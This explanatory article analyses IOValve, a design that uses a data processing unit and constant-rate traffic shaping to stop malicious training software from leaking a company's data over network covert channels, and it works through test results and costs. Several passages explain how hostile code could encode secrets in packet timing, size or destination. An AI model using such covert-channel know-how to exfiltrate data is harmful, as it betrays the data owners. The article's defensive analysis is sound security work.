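IOValve is a modern version of such a network unit. Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft Research, MIT and Princeton, presented it at the CCS security conference in Taipei in October 2025. Their design makes the whole server the sandbox and leaves the covert channels inside it open. The company rents a bare-metal server, so no other tenant runs programs on it. The malicious package can still signal from one GPU to another through host memory, but the company rents both GPUs, so nobody outside receives the signal. Data can leave the server only through a network cable, and a data processing unit (DPU) under the company's control sits between the host and that cable.

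### How a data processing unit works

A DPU plugs into a server's PCIe bus like an ordinary network card, but it contains a complete second computer. Each NVIDIA BlueField-3 card that Lee and colleagues used has 16 Arm cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a 128-gigabyte solid-state drive, and runs its own copy of Linux. The card's network hardware can perform RDMA and encrypt packets without using the Arm cores. A PCIe switch on the card connects it to the host.

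*Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another part of the BlueField-3, a hardware packet switch that can filter and forward 400 Gbit/s but supports only a few simple operations. In the paper's tests, the Arm cores read from memory at 610 Gbit/s and the host's processor at 1,560 Gbit/s. The DPU is thus a much weaker computer than the host, but it needs far less power because it only has to move and check data.

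Cloud providers mostly use DPUs to run firewalls, encryption and virtual networks, which frees the host's processor cores for customers. In the usual arrangement, which NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* calls DPU mode, the host can still use a network card. Software on the Arm cores can inspect the first packet of each new connection and install a rule in the hardware switch. Later packets follow that rule and bypass the Arm cores, which is faster.

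This makes a good firewall, because an attacker who takes over the host's kernel cannot change the rules. But the network hardware still fetches the permitted packets from host memory, where untrusted code can delay them. IOValve therefore hides the network hardware from the host and exposes only a device for copying data, while the DPU sends all the packets.

### Whom the company has to trust

IOValve protects only the confidentiality of the data. The malicious package can still stop the training run, corrupt the gradients or plant a backdoor in the finished model. Lee and colleagues leave these attacks out of their threat model.

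Within that limit, the threat model is unusually broad. The company does not have to trust the training software, the host's operating system, the provider's software or the network switches. The threat model also includes hardware side channels that software can exploit without physical access, and attempts to use them as covert channels. Ryoan, Chiron and Erebor all excluded such channels.

In return, the company has to trust the provider's hardware and the physical security of the data centre. Lee and colleagues exclude even simple physical attacks, such as plugging in a second network card. They reason that a cloud company's developers and administrators may be able to access the whole cloud from their desks, while the much smaller staff inside a data centre can tamper with only one site, under cameras and guards. Hackers who break in over the network cannot touch the hardware.

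The argument is reasonable for remote attackers, who are probably the larger group. But IOValve alone gives less protection than an enclave against someone inside the building. An enclave encrypts its data in memory and IOValve does not, so a technician with a device on the memory bus could probably read the records directly.

The company must also trust IOValve itself, including the DPU's firmware. The DPU accepts code and policies from the company only during set-up and then keeps to them until a reset. Its configuration is public except for the encryption keys.

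### Preparing the server

The DPU has to be the server's only network device, so Lee and colleagues installed no other network card in their test machines and left the motherboards' Ethernet sockets unconnected. They also ran a cable from the DPU to the port of the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that can restart the server. This lets the DPU reset the host and keeps the controller's port off the outside network.

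Many GPU clusters would fail this condition. NVIDIA says that cloud providers have used its DPUs to manage traffic between a cluster and its users, while separate cards called SuperNICs connect the GPUs in different servers. Gradients sent between servers would therefore bypass the DPU. A newer NVIDIA architecture, BlueField Astra, lets the DPU configure the SuperNICs, but NVIDIA says that the SuperNICs still carry the tenants' traffic. To use IOValve, the provider would have to disconnect the SuperNICs and send everything through the DPU.

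The DPU must also ignore administrative commands from the host. BlueField cards have a setting for this called Zero Trust mode, which NVIDIA says can stop the host from installing firmware on the card, taking ownership of the network port, reading hardware counters or using the card's management link. The SemiAnalysis testers found such a link open at one provider. The cards arrive in ordinary DPU mode or as plain network cards, so somebody has to switch Zero Trust on. It can't then be switched off from the host, but it can be from the DPU's own operating system or its management controller. The company therefore needs to know who holds the password to that controller.

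The host must have no access to the DPU's memory. Lee and colleagues say that BlueField cards block this access by default, citing a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Each DPU must also be used by only one tenant, since two tenants on the same card could signal to each other through it.

Once the hardware is ready, the company sets up each server remotely:

1. The DPU starts a small Linux system with a web server. The company supplies an image containing IOValve's monitoring software, and the DPU restarts from that image.
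2. The company sends the DPU a second image, which contains the host's operating system, the training software and IOValve's host-side libraries.
3. The DPU resets the host and makes it start from the second image, either over a network connection or from a disk that the DPU emulates.
4. The company uses attestation to check which software the DPU is running. BlueField cards support a standard for this called SPDM.
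5. The company gives each DPU its own secret keys. The DPUs use these to identify each other and to set up encrypted connections between themselves and with the company's own machines.

The company can then send its records without attesting the host, because the design assumes that everything on the host may be hostile. A poisoned package in the host's image therefore does not weaken the protection. The attestation covers the monitor, which the company can choose and inspect. This is an advantage over an enclave, whose attestation covers the training software but cannot show that the software is harmless.

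The set-up is the least developed part of the work. Lee and colleagues rely on existing tools for it and do not describe their own implementation.

### What may leave the server

The DPU blocks all traffic that lacks authentication or encryption under the company's keys. During set-up, the company lists the machines that the DPU may communicate with, and software on the host cannot add to this list. In our example, each DPU may communicate only with the other server's DPU and with the company's own machines.

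The DPU also regularises its traffic with the other DPU, sending packets of one size at fixed intervals whatever the host does.

The company's own machines may lack the hardware for this scheme. In that case, the DPU stores all the incoming records on its own drive before passing them to the host, and stores the results there before sending them back to the company's machines. The host then has no direct influence on the timing of these transfers.

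The 128-gigabyte drive in the test cards can easily hold a gigabyte of records, but not the finished model, which is 140 gigabytes, the same size as the gradient. The company could store half of the model on each DPU, or save it with fewer bits per parameter.

### How a piece of the gradient travels

In ordinary training, the network card reads each chunk of the gradient from host memory and transmits it. IOValve replaces this single transfer with three. Lee and colleagues describe the stages as a pull, a push to the other DPU and a push to its host:

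1. On the first host, a plugin for NCCL passes the chunk to a library called the adapter. The adapter puts it in a send buffer in host memory.
2. A program on the DPU, the puller, checks this buffer periodically. If it finds a new chunk and the DPU has room, it has the DPU's DMA engine copy the chunk into DPU memory.
3. Another program on the DPU, the regulariser, sends a message to the second DPU at fixed intervals. The message contains the chunk if one is ready and the second DPU has room for it. Otherwise it contains dummy data. The network hardware encrypts both kinds.
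4. On the second DPU, the pusher checks for new chunks and copies them into a receive buffer in its host's memory when there is space.
5. The adapter and plugin on the second host pass the chunk to NCCL, which delivers it to the GPU.

The Arm cores only check the buffers and issue commands. The DMA engine and network hardware move the data, which avoids extra copying by the slower Arm cores. PyTorch needs no changes because NCCL accepts plugins for unusual networks.

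Every message is the same size, 256 KiB in the main tests. At that size, our company's 140-gigabyte gradient takes about 534,000 messages in each direction at every training step.

Unlike in ordinary RDMA, the network hardware never reads host memory. Lee and colleagues impose three restrictions. The host's processor cannot access DPU memory, the network hardware cannot access host memory, and the host cannot access or congest the link between the network hardware and DPU memory.

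The malicious package might signal a 1 by putting load on the host's memory, which slows the puller's copy. The chunk may then miss its place in the schedule, in which case the regulariser sends dummy data and the real chunk leaves in a later message. This slows the training, but if the schedule holds, an insider at the network switch sees an encrypted message of the usual size at the usual time.

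Training software can open many connections between the same two servers, and the number of connections could carry information. The adapter therefore combines them on the host. The DPUs keep a single connection, with one buffer for each direction, from set-up until the session ends.

### Sharing a buffer without locks

The host and the DPU share buffers in host memory, so they need a consistent record of which slots are full. Each buffer is a ring, so the last slot is followed by the first. A head index marks where the producer will write the next chunk, and a tail index marks where the consumer will read the next one. For outgoing data, the host is the producer and the DPU is the consumer.

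Locks and uninterruptible instructions, which normally coordinate two programs on one processor, are difficult to use here because the DPU reads the host's indexes across the PCIe bus and may do so during an update. The x86 and Arm processors also follow different rules about the order in which other devices see their writes to memory. NVIDIA offers a synchronisation tool, but Lee and colleagues found it slow and wanted a method that would work on other DPUs.

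Each block of indexes has one counter at its start and another at its end. Suppose both counters are at 41 and the host has just written a chunk into slot 7. The host raises the first counter to 42, moves the head index from 7 to 8, and then raises the second counter to 42. The DPU copies the block from start to end. If the counters in its copy differ, an update was under way, so the DPU discards the copy and tries again later.

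A single counter would also work but take more DMA commands, which are slow. Because the host cannot read DPU memory, the DPU writes a copy of its own indexes into a separate area of host memory.

The DPU and the host often work with slightly outdated indices, but this does no harm. If the DPU has an old head index, it does not detect a new chunk until its next check. If the host has an old tail index, it treats the buffer as fuller than it is and waits.

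A compromised host can ignore these rules and write false values. The paper's algorithms limit the damage because the DPU uses the host's index only to check whether a chunk is waiting, and calculates the chunk's address from its own index. False values can therefore make the DPU copy rubbish or miss a chunk, which harms the training run, but they do not send the DPU to an address the attacker chooses.

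### How much code the design adds

IOValve itself is small. Lee and colleagues give the following counts for their C code:

| Component | Where it runs | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Puller and pusher | DPU | 805 |
| Regulariser | DPU | 893 |
| Ring buffer | DPU and host | 255 |
| Adapter | Host | 258 |
| NCCL plugin | Host | 350 |

The components on the DPU total 1,953 lines of code, few enough for the company to review in full. The adapter and the plugin run on the host, so the company does not have to trust them to keep its data confidential.

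The line counts leave out most of the trusted computing base, which is far larger than 1,953 lines. They exclude the libraries that the code uses, such as NVIDIA's DOCA programming tools and the standard RDMA libraries. They also exclude the DPU's Linux kernel, drivers and firmware, and its network hardware, which must encrypt correctly.

The number of lines of code that an attacker can reach matters more than the total, and IOValve compares well with the sandboxes on the host by this measure. A container with a GPU exposes most of NVIDIA's driver to untrusted code. An IOValve host can do little more than leave fixed-size messages in fixed places and send low-level PCIe requests to the card. The malicious package cannot exploit a bug in the DPU's web server, for example, if it cannot connect to that server.

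### The congestion tests

The host and the DPU still share two pieces of hardware, the host's memory and the PCIe switch on the DPU. Lee and colleagues tested whether untrusted code could use either to delay network traffic. They timed small RDMA writes over a 100 Gbit/s cable, as described in the first section, and took 1,000 measurements under each condition.

In the baseline tests, the data went to host memory, as in ordinary training. In the IOValve tests, the two DPUs exchanged data using only their own memory. One program put load on the host's memory from every processor core. Another put load on the PCIe switch by repeatedly reading the DPU's configuration data, because an IOValve host cannot send large amounts of data to the card.

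To compare the measurements, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

where F₁(t) is the share of measurements without load that took at most t microseconds, and F₂(t) is the share with load. The distance is the largest gap between these shares for any t. It is 0 if the two sets of measurements have the same distribution, and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

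| Load on the receiving host | Host memory: average round trip | Host memory: distance from no load | DPU memory: average round trip | DPU memory: distance from no load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 µs | – | 7.04 µs | – |
| Memory | 8.75 µs | 1 | 7.09 µs | 0.069 |
| PCIe | 20% longer | 0.997 | 0.85% longer | 0.09 |

The round trip to DPU memory takes longer even without load because this memory is slower. But memory load on the host added 2.69 microseconds to the baseline round trip and only 0.05 to the one between DPUs. PCIe load added about 1.2 microseconds to the baseline and 0.06 between DPUs. Moving the data off the host thus removed at least 95% of the added delay in both tests, which is strong evidence for the design's central idea.

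### Whether the remaining differences are real

In their conference talk, Lee and colleagues called the DPU measurements with and without memory load indistinguishable. The numbers do not quite support this. Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* gives the usual threshold for deciding whether two large samples differ:

c √((m + n) / (mn))

m and n are the sample sizes, and c is 1.358 if the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 measurements in each sample, the threshold is about 0.061. Both DPU distances, 0.069 and 0.09, are above it. If load had no effect, a distance of 0.069 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and a distance of 0.09 or more roughly once in a thousand tests. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the measurements are independent.

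The assumption that timing measurements are independent may well be wrong. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) explain in *SILENT* that one measurement often affects the next, for example by changing what is in a cache or how fast the processor runs. Tests that ignore this produce too many false alarms. An earlier tool had reported a timing leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that researchers could not find in the code, and Dunsche and colleagues traced the report to strongly correlated measurements.

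Slow drift could have the same effect. If the team took all the measurements without load first and all those with load afterwards, a small change in temperature or clock speed in between would look like an effect of the load. Comparing two sets of measurements without load, taken at different times, would test this. If their distance was also about 0.07, the load would probably not be responsible. The paper does not include this comparison.

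Even a real difference would be hard to exploit. Suppose the sender is equally likely to apply load or not, and the listener guesses by checking whether a measurement is above a cutoff. With the best cutoff, the listener is right with probability

(1 + D) / 2

The listener can identify a bit correctly from a single measurement 100% of the time with ordinary RDMA under memory load. With the DPU, the accuracy is 53.5% under memory load and 54.5% under PCIe load, barely better than chance. The listener could still reach 99% confidence in one bit by taking the majority of about 1,100 independent measurements under memory load, or about 660 under PCIe load.

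How long that takes depends on what counts as a measurement. According to the manual for the measuring tool, DOKK's *qperf*, a test runs for a set time unless the user asks for a set number of messages. Each of the 1,000 values is therefore probably an average over many round trips. Single round trips vary more than averages do, and a listener timing single packets would find the two conditions harder to tell apart. This also applies to the baseline, so a distance of 1 between averages does not prove that one late packet reveals a bit.

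There is also some doubt about why the PCIe load had so little effect. Lee and colleagues expect even a better way of congesting the switch to fail, because the network hardware and the Arm processor connect directly through an internal mesh. *TurboRetry* (2026), a study that uses the same card to defend servers against floods of connection requests, instead describes a layout in which network traffic has to cross the PCIe switch to reach the Arm processor. Public measurements do not settle the matter, since Chang and colleagues found no benchmarks for several of the card's internal links. If *TurboRetry* is right, the evidence that the design withstands PCIe congestion comes only from the one load program that Lee and colleagues tried.

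### What the tests left out

The tests measured bare RDMA transfers, without the puller, pusher and regulariser running and with nothing else competing for the DPU's processor. Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid extra delays that would hide the effect of congestion. This was sensible for comparing the two memories, but the tests did not measure when messages leave the complete system.

The missing programs could themselves create a covert channel. The puller copies a chunk only when the host has a new one, so untrusted code can influence when the DPU's memory is busy. The network hardware reads outgoing messages from that same memory. Lee and colleagues did not test congestion in DPU memory because the host has no access to it, but the host could still interfere indirectly through the puller.

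Competition for a DPU's memory can slow network software. Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, used BlueField-3 cards to run a program that collects and forwards messages for scientific applications. When they ran a memory-heavy program on one of the DPU's other cores, the first program's performance fell by 17%. Heavy traffic between the host and the DPU had no significant effect, which fits the result of the PCIe test, but this experiment could not have detected delays of a few nanoseconds.

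The effect in IOValve is probably much smaller than 17%. Wahlgren and colleagues' program uses the Arm cores to read and copy every message, while in IOValve the DMA engine does the copying. The puller also must stop when the DPU's send buffer is full, so over time it cannot copy data faster than the regulariser sends it. On a 100 Gbit/s cable, its copies would use at most about a sixth of the memory bandwidth that Chang and colleagues measured. But a covert channel needs only a small, repeatable delay, and the MIG barrier channel worked with a slowdown of 0.7%.

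Dummy messages raise a similar concern. The regulariser takes them from a different part of DPU memory than the real chunks. If the network hardware could read one part slightly faster than the other, the timing of a message might show whether it was real, even if the message was encrypted. This matters because the malicious package can influence how many real messages there are.

Newer hardware would need its own tests. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 has a faster processor from the Grace family and, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField 4 DPU*, supports the attestation that IOValve needs. But a faster processor does not necessarily reduce the load on main memory. Wahlgren and colleagues tested a Grace processor with a separate network card and found that it fetched 48% of the received data from main memory, compared with 30% on the BlueField-3 and almost none on an Intel server,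 where the network card can place data directly in the processor's cache.

The load programs in the congestion tests also ran at full strength and did not try to send a message. A real attacker would try many patterns of activity and keep whichever the listener could read best. A convincing test would run the complete system during a real training job, let an adaptive sender on the host try to signal, and record with a precise clock when each message appears on the cable. The sender should be active in some periods and idle in others, in random order, so that slow drift could not be mistaken for a signal.

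## Constant-rate network traffic and what it costs

Separate hardware makes it hard for untrusted code to delay packets by loading the host's memory. But the code still decides when it sends data, how much, and to whom. A DPU that only encrypted and forwarded each message would reveal all of this to anyone watching the cable. IOValve therefore replaces the host's traffic with a constant stream of identical-looking messages, which uses bandwidth even when the training job has nothing to send.

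### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of messages but not their length or number. In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers on recordings of encrypted connections to identify which of 128 websites a user had visited. The best classifiers were still right more than 80% of the time against each of nine countermeasures, most of which pad packets. A classifier given only the total number of bytes sent in each direction was right 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

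Those websites leaked by accident, but a malicious package can deliberately choose a code that is easy to read. It can encode data in the length, destination or timing of its packets. If it can set the length of a packet anywhere from 64 to 1,500 bytes, each packet carries about 10 bits. If it can choose which of seven partner servers gets the next message, each choice carries up to 2.8 bits, and at 1,000 messages a second a 256-bit key leaks in a tenth of a second. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the timing of a packet can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information. In practice, the precision of the listener's clock and the noise on the network limit the amount.

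IOValve has a countermeasure for each of these:

| What the listener can observe | How untrusted code could use it | What IOValve does |
|---|---|---|
| Message size | Send short or long messages | Splits or pads all data into units of one size |
| Spacing | Send early or late | Sends at fixed intervals |
| Silence | Stop sending for a while | Sends encrypted dummy data |
| Destination | Choose who gets the next message | Serves every partner in turn |
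| Connection set-up | Open and close connections in a pattern | Keeps one connection per pair of servers for the whole session |
| Packet headers | Hide values in unused fields | Lets only the DPU create packets |

The small messages that manage the transfer need the same treatment. Before sending, each DPU reads a few bytes from its partner's memory to check for free space. Lee and colleagues made these reads uniform in size too and regularised the acknowledgements.

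Ideally, the traffic that the listener observes is then statistically independent of the secret. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and any observation o,

P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂)

The channel has zero capacity when both secrets produce the same distribution. Repeating the signal overcomes added noise, but it does not help in this case.

### BuFLO and the length of the session

The usual reference for this technique is BuFLO, the Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator, from the same 2012 paper. Dyer and colleagues called the idea a "folklore" countermeasure and did not claim to have invented it. The technique is a form of Lampson's masking. Chiron used a fixed schedule for its training enclaves in 2018.

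BuFLO has three settings: the packet size, the interval between packets, and the minimum time it keeps sending. If a web page takes longer than that to load, BuFLO continues until it finishes. Dyer and colleagues designed it as an inefficient extreme, to find out whether any countermeasure of this kind could work.

In simulations that assumed perfect timing, constant-rate traffic effectively hid which website was being visited only when it added a lot of extra traffic. With 1,000-byte packets every 40 milliseconds and no minimum duration, traffic almost doubled, yet a classifier still identified 27% of the websites. The packets all looked the same, but larger pages took longer to send. With 1,500-byte packets every 20 milliseconds for at least 10 seconds, the classifier's accuracy fell to 5%, but the extra traffic was more than four times the original.

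Our company has to avoid the same leak. If the constant stream stopped as soon as training finished, the malicious package could signal by finishing early or late. Choosing which second of an hour to finish in would convey about 12 bits. IOValve keeps its connections open until the session ends, so the company should set the end time in advance. For example, it could book the servers for 48 hours and have the DPUs send dummy data for whatever time is left after training.

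### Shaping that follows demand

Constant shaping is expensive for a service whose traffic comes in bursts, so later systems tried to follow demand without revealing secrets.

*Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2019) protects a cloud customer's server, such as one hosting a medical website, from other tenants who share its network link. Part of Pacer runs in the hypervisor and sends packets on a schedule, with dummy packets when the server has nothing ready. Different kinds of traffic can have different schedules, as long as the customer picks them using only public information. If a video's resolution is public, for instance, each resolution can have its own schedule. Pacer also sends nothing until a request arrives, which saves bandwidth when the server is idle.

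Mehta and colleagues proved, using a mathematical model of Pacer's design, that an observer learns nothing about the server's secrets from the shape of its traffic. Pacer reduces padding by grouping similar items and padding each to the size of the largest in its group. Sorting 1,218 videos into 19 groups gave an average padding overhead of 4x. For a medical website, the padding overhead was 143%, peak throughput fell by 14%, and responses took 10 to 18 times as long as on an unprotected server.

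*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) instead allows a small, measurable leak. It runs on a separate machine at the edge of a private network. At regular intervals, it counts the bytes waiting to leave, adds a random positive or negative number, and sends the total number of bytes. If the total is more than the data waiting, NetShaper fills the difference with dummy bytes. If it is less, some data waits for a later interval.

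The random number provides differential privacy, a guarantee originally developed for databases. For any two similar streams of traffic, d and d′, and any set R of possible observations,

P(M(d) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ R) + δ

M(d) is the traffic an observer sees when the real stream is d. Two streams count as similar if they differ by no more than a chosen number of bytes in any time window of a chosen length. For similar streams, the parameter ε limits how much more likely an observation can be under one than under the other, and δ is a small probability that this limit fails. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

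The guarantee weakens as the stream goes on, because each interval leaks a little more information. In one configuration, ε was 1 for a five-second window, 8.9 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. At 8.9, an observation can be more than 7,000 times as likely under one stream as under the other, so the guarantee offers little protection for a training run that lasts days.

NetShaper did much better against real classifiers than this suggests. The strongest classifier identified unprotected videos with 99% accuracy, but NetShaper defeated it even with ε at 1,000, though Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that values above about 200 offer no meaningful theoretical guarantee. NetShaper's bandwidth overhead was about a thousandth of that of constant shaping, although the constant stream had to allow for 1,000 simultaneous users.

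### Why these guarantees fail against a malicious sender

Both systems assume that the protected software does not leak its own secrets. Sabzi and colleagues state this assumption and exclude covert attacks. In Pacer, the software inside the server chooses the schedule, and the proof holds only if that choice does not depend on secrets.

A malicious package would choose each response's schedule according to the secret. With 19 schedules to choose from, each response carries up to 4.2 bits, and 61 responses are enough for a 256-bit key. Using a single schedule would close this channel but leave another. Pacer starts sending when a request arrives, on the assumption that the time of the request reveals nothing. In a training job, untrusted code runs on both servers, so the code making the request can signal through its timing.

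NetShaper fails for a different reason. Its noise hides the difference between two similar streams, but a malicious sender can control how much the streams differ. In one of the configurations, the streams could differ by up to 2.5 megabytes, which was hidden well by noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes. But if the malicious package sends either nothing or 100 megabytes in an interval, the two cases are 5.6 standard deviations apart, and a listener who uses the midpoint as a cutoff is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. NetShaper limits how much it sends at once, but our company would have to set that limit high enough for gradients.

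If the company defined any two streams that fit on the link as similar, the guarantee would cover malicious code too. But at the same level of privacy, the standard deviation of the noise would be about seven times the most data the link could carry in the window. Most intervals would be empty or full regardless of demand, so this would save little over a constant stream. The leak would also keep growing with time.

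Lee and colleagues chose constant shaping for this reason, and because it suits training. Collective operations send large amounts of data in a nearly uniform pattern, so padding them wastes much less than padding web traffic.

Limiting how much information timing can carry is a compromise that works against malicious senders. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes how to do this by delaying a system's outputs, though a lower limit reduces performance more. Our company could apply the same principle by letting the DPU choose among four sending rates once an hour. Each choice would reveal at most two bits, so a 256-bit key would take more than five days to leak. Unlike a constant rate, this allows some leakage, but the amount may be acceptable for a short job.

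### Keeping to the schedule

A constant stream also requires that delays in sending packets not depend on the secret. Pacer's hypervisor component runs on the same server as the software it protects, so it prepares packets early and then waits in a tight loop for the exact moment to send them. This hides most delays, but activity on the memory or PCIe bus could still hold up the final command to the network card. Mehta and colleagues looked for such delays and found no clear evidence of them, but could not rule them out.

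They suggested a network card that copies packets into its own memory ahead of time and sends them by its own clock. IOValve does the first part, since the data is already in DPU memory when it is due to be sent. But a program on the DPU's Arm cores still starts each transfer, and the untested interference described in the previous section could affect that program. Some network cards can already send packets at a set time, which would probably make the schedule more reliable.

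### Choosing the size of a unit

IOValve's default unit is 256 KiB, or 262,144 bytes. On a 100 Gbit/s link, one unit takes

8 × 262,144 / 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 21 microseconds

so the link can carry about 47,700 units a second. At that rate, our company's gradient takes at least 11.2 seconds in each direction. Almost none of that is padding, because the gradient is so much larger than a unit.

Small messages need a lot of padding. A 64 KiB message leaves 192 KiB of its 256 KiB unit to fill, so 75% of what the DPU sends is padding. A 257 KiB message needs two units, and almost half of their combined size is padding.

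Smaller units waste less on small messages but increase the number of transfers the DPU has to manage. Lee and colleagues found that basic throughput improved with transfer size up to about 512 KiB, but in collective operations 512 KiB and 1 MiB units were worse than 256 KiB ones because each unit took longer to arrive. Mixing sizes would reduce the waste but create a new covert channel. If untrusted code could control which of two sizes came next, each unit would carry one bit, or up to 48 kbit/s on a full link.

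The company also has to choose a sending rate before the untrusted code reads any records. At the full rate, each DPU transmits 12.5 gigabytes a second all day, or more than a petabyte, even if the GPUs spend most of that time computing. Halving the rate frees half of the bandwidth for the provider's other customers but doubles the minimum time for a gradient exchange to 22 seconds.

### More than two servers

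Lee and colleagues tested only two servers, so the calculation in this subsection goes beyond their paper. As in their implementation, each DPU serves its partners in turn and keeps two buffers for each. The calculation also assumes that every partner gets an equal share of the turns, and it ignores all other overheads.

Suppose each server has n partners, the link carries B bits a second, and a unit has u bits. Then each partner gets a bandwidth of

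B / n

and its turn comes once every

nu / B

seconds. If each buffer holds b units, the DPU needs memory for

2nbu

bits. The table uses a 100 Gbit/s link, 256 KiB units and four units per buffer, with every server connected to every other.

| Servers | Bandwidth per partner | Time between turns | DPU buffer memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 Gbit/s | 21 µs | 2 MiB |
| 8 | 14 Gbit/s | 147 µs | 14 MiB |
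| 64 | 1.6 Gbit/s | 1.3 ms | 126 MiB |
| 1,024 | 0.1 Gbit/s | 21 ms | 2 GiB |

Bandwidth is a much bigger problem than memory, and how serious it is depends on the communication pattern. Memory is a minor problem because the cards in the tests had 16 gigabytes. The company would not need large buffers either, since buffer size hardly affected throughput in the tests.

In a ring AllReduce, each server sends data only to the next server in the ring. With eight servers, only one turn in seven can carry real data, and the rest carry dummies. With 64 servers, only one turn in 63 can. Each of k servers has to send its neighbour 2(k − 1)/k times the size of the gradient, which is 245 gigabytes for eight servers. Sending this would take about 20 seconds on the whole link but 137 seconds on a seventh of it. For 64 servers, the transfer time per training step rises from 22 seconds to 23 minutes.

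The company can avoid most of this by planning the traffic in advance. IOValve lets the customer specify each server's partners, so the company could list only the two neighbours in the ring. Half the turns would still go to the neighbour that needs no data, unless the company also scheduled fewer turns for it.

Another option is to change the pattern to fit the schedule. Each server could divide its gradient into k pieces, keep one and send one to each of the others. Each server would then add up the pieces it received and send the sum to all the others. The total amount of data is the same as in the ring but is spread evenly over all the partners, so every turn is useful. For 64 servers, the exchange would again take about 22 seconds. However, the messages would be smaller, and small gradients would need a lot of padding.

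Both solutions require the company to know the pattern before the job starts. A job that alternates between patterns would leave many turns empty at any given moment, and the DPU could not reassign them without revealing which pattern the job was using.

### What IOValve costs in practice

Lee and colleagues compared IOValve with ordinary NCCL, which used RDMA directly from host memory. They tested communication alone, then ran three unmodified applications. The fine-tuning test trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on up to 500 examples. The inference test ran the smaller model across both GPUs. The third application, DeePMD, trains neural networks to simulate the movement of atoms and molecules.

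| Test | IOValve compared with ordinary NCCL |
|---|---|
| Latency, messages of 64 bytes to 128 KiB | 77% to 2.8 times higher |
| Throughput, transfers of 64 bytes to 1 MiB | 17–39% lower |
| Collective operations, small data (for example, under 2 MB) | Throughput 61% to 6.1 times lower |
| Collective operations, 2–30 MB | Throughput 34–90% lower |
| Collective operations, over 30 MB | Throughput 19–39% lower |
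| Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and 70B | 2.1–4.1% more time |
| Batch inference with Llama 3 8B, at peak | Throughput 1.4% lower |
| DeePMD training | 3.4% more time |
| DeePMD fine-tuning | 5.1% more time |

The paper's figures for collective operations are hard to interpret. A throughput "6.1 times lower" presumably means that ordinary NCCL was about six times as fast, a drop of roughly 84%. A 90% drop for medium-sized data would be worse than the worst result for small data, which contradicts the general trend. The percentages probably measure how much faster ordinary NCCL was. If so, IOValve's throughput on collectives over 30 megabytes was 16–28% lower.

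Latency rises because each message now makes three trips instead of one. Over a real network with switches, the relative increase would be smaller, since the switches would slow both systems. Throughput falls less because the three stages can work on different pieces of data at the same time. Small collectives do worst because the extra trips slow them down and because, as Lee and colleagues explained in their conference talk, their units consist mostly of dummy data. With 64 KiB units, their worst result improved from 6.1 times lower to 3.5 times lower.

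The applications slow down much less because they spend most of their time computing. Suppose the GPUs wait for the network during 10% of a training step, and network throughput falls by 30%. The waiting time grows by 43%, but the whole step takes only 4.3% longer. Programs can reduce the slowdown further by computing while data is in transit. In the fine-tuning tests, the relative overhead fell as the model or the number of examples grew, since both added computation.

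### How far the results apply

The same reasoning shows why these results may not hold on newer hardware. Each of the two servers had one Tesla P40, a GPU from 2016 with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a single 100 Gbit/s cable connected them. With slow GPUs, computation takes up more of the running time, so network delays add proportionally less to it. If the GPUs had been ten times as fast and the network the same, the 4.1% overhead in fine-tuning would have grown to about 15–26%. This rough estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes that all the overhead comes from waiting for the network and that network throughput falls by 17–39%. Modern clusters also have much faster networks, which would reduce the waiting time, but only if the DPU could keep up with them.

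The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, also kept communication low. It compresses the original model to four bits per parameter and trains only a small set of added parameters. Our company wants to change all 70 billion parameters, so it has to exchange the full gradient at every step. At a throughput 17–39% below the cable's full speed, the exchange would take 13 to 18 seconds instead of 11.2, making each step roughly 2 to 7 seconds longer unless the GPUs could compute during the exchange. That delay could be minor if a step takes several minutes, but significant if it takes 20 seconds.

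The baseline was also slower than it would be on many clusters. The GPUs in the tests could not exchange data directly with the network card, so ordinary NCCL also had to go through host memory. With GPUDirect RDMA, ordinary NCCL bypasses host memory, and the comparison would probably be less favourable to IOValve.

IOValve sends RDMA traffic over Ethernet because the DPU can encrypt it in hardware with IPsec, a standard method for encrypting internet traffic. InfiniBand needs its own encryption methods, and Lee and colleagues say none of these is widely available. A provider whose GPU servers use InfiniBand therefore could not adopt the design without changing it.

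The results support the narrower claim that, on two servers, constant-rate shaping adds little overhead to jobs that compute for a long time between large exchanges of data. They don't show how it performs on dozens of servers with fast GPUs.

### Why chat fits poorly

A chatbot's users send prompts of unpredictable length at unpredictable times and expect the first words of the answer within about a second. The chatbot usually sends its answer piece by piece, so an observer can estimate the length of each piece from the size of the encrypted packets. Regularising the traffic between the DPU and the user would hide these lengths, but Lee and colleagues note that the units of traffic would have to be large enough for long prompts and answers, which would add considerable overhead.

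If the DPU sent and received 1 KiB every 50 milliseconds for each user, short answers would arrive smoothly, but uploading a 200 KiB document would take ten seconds. At 20 KiB every 50 milliseconds, the upload would take half a second, but each user would need more than 3 Mbit/s in both directions for the whole session, even while reading or away from the keyboard. Opening a stream only when somebody starts typing would save bandwidth but reveal when people use the service.

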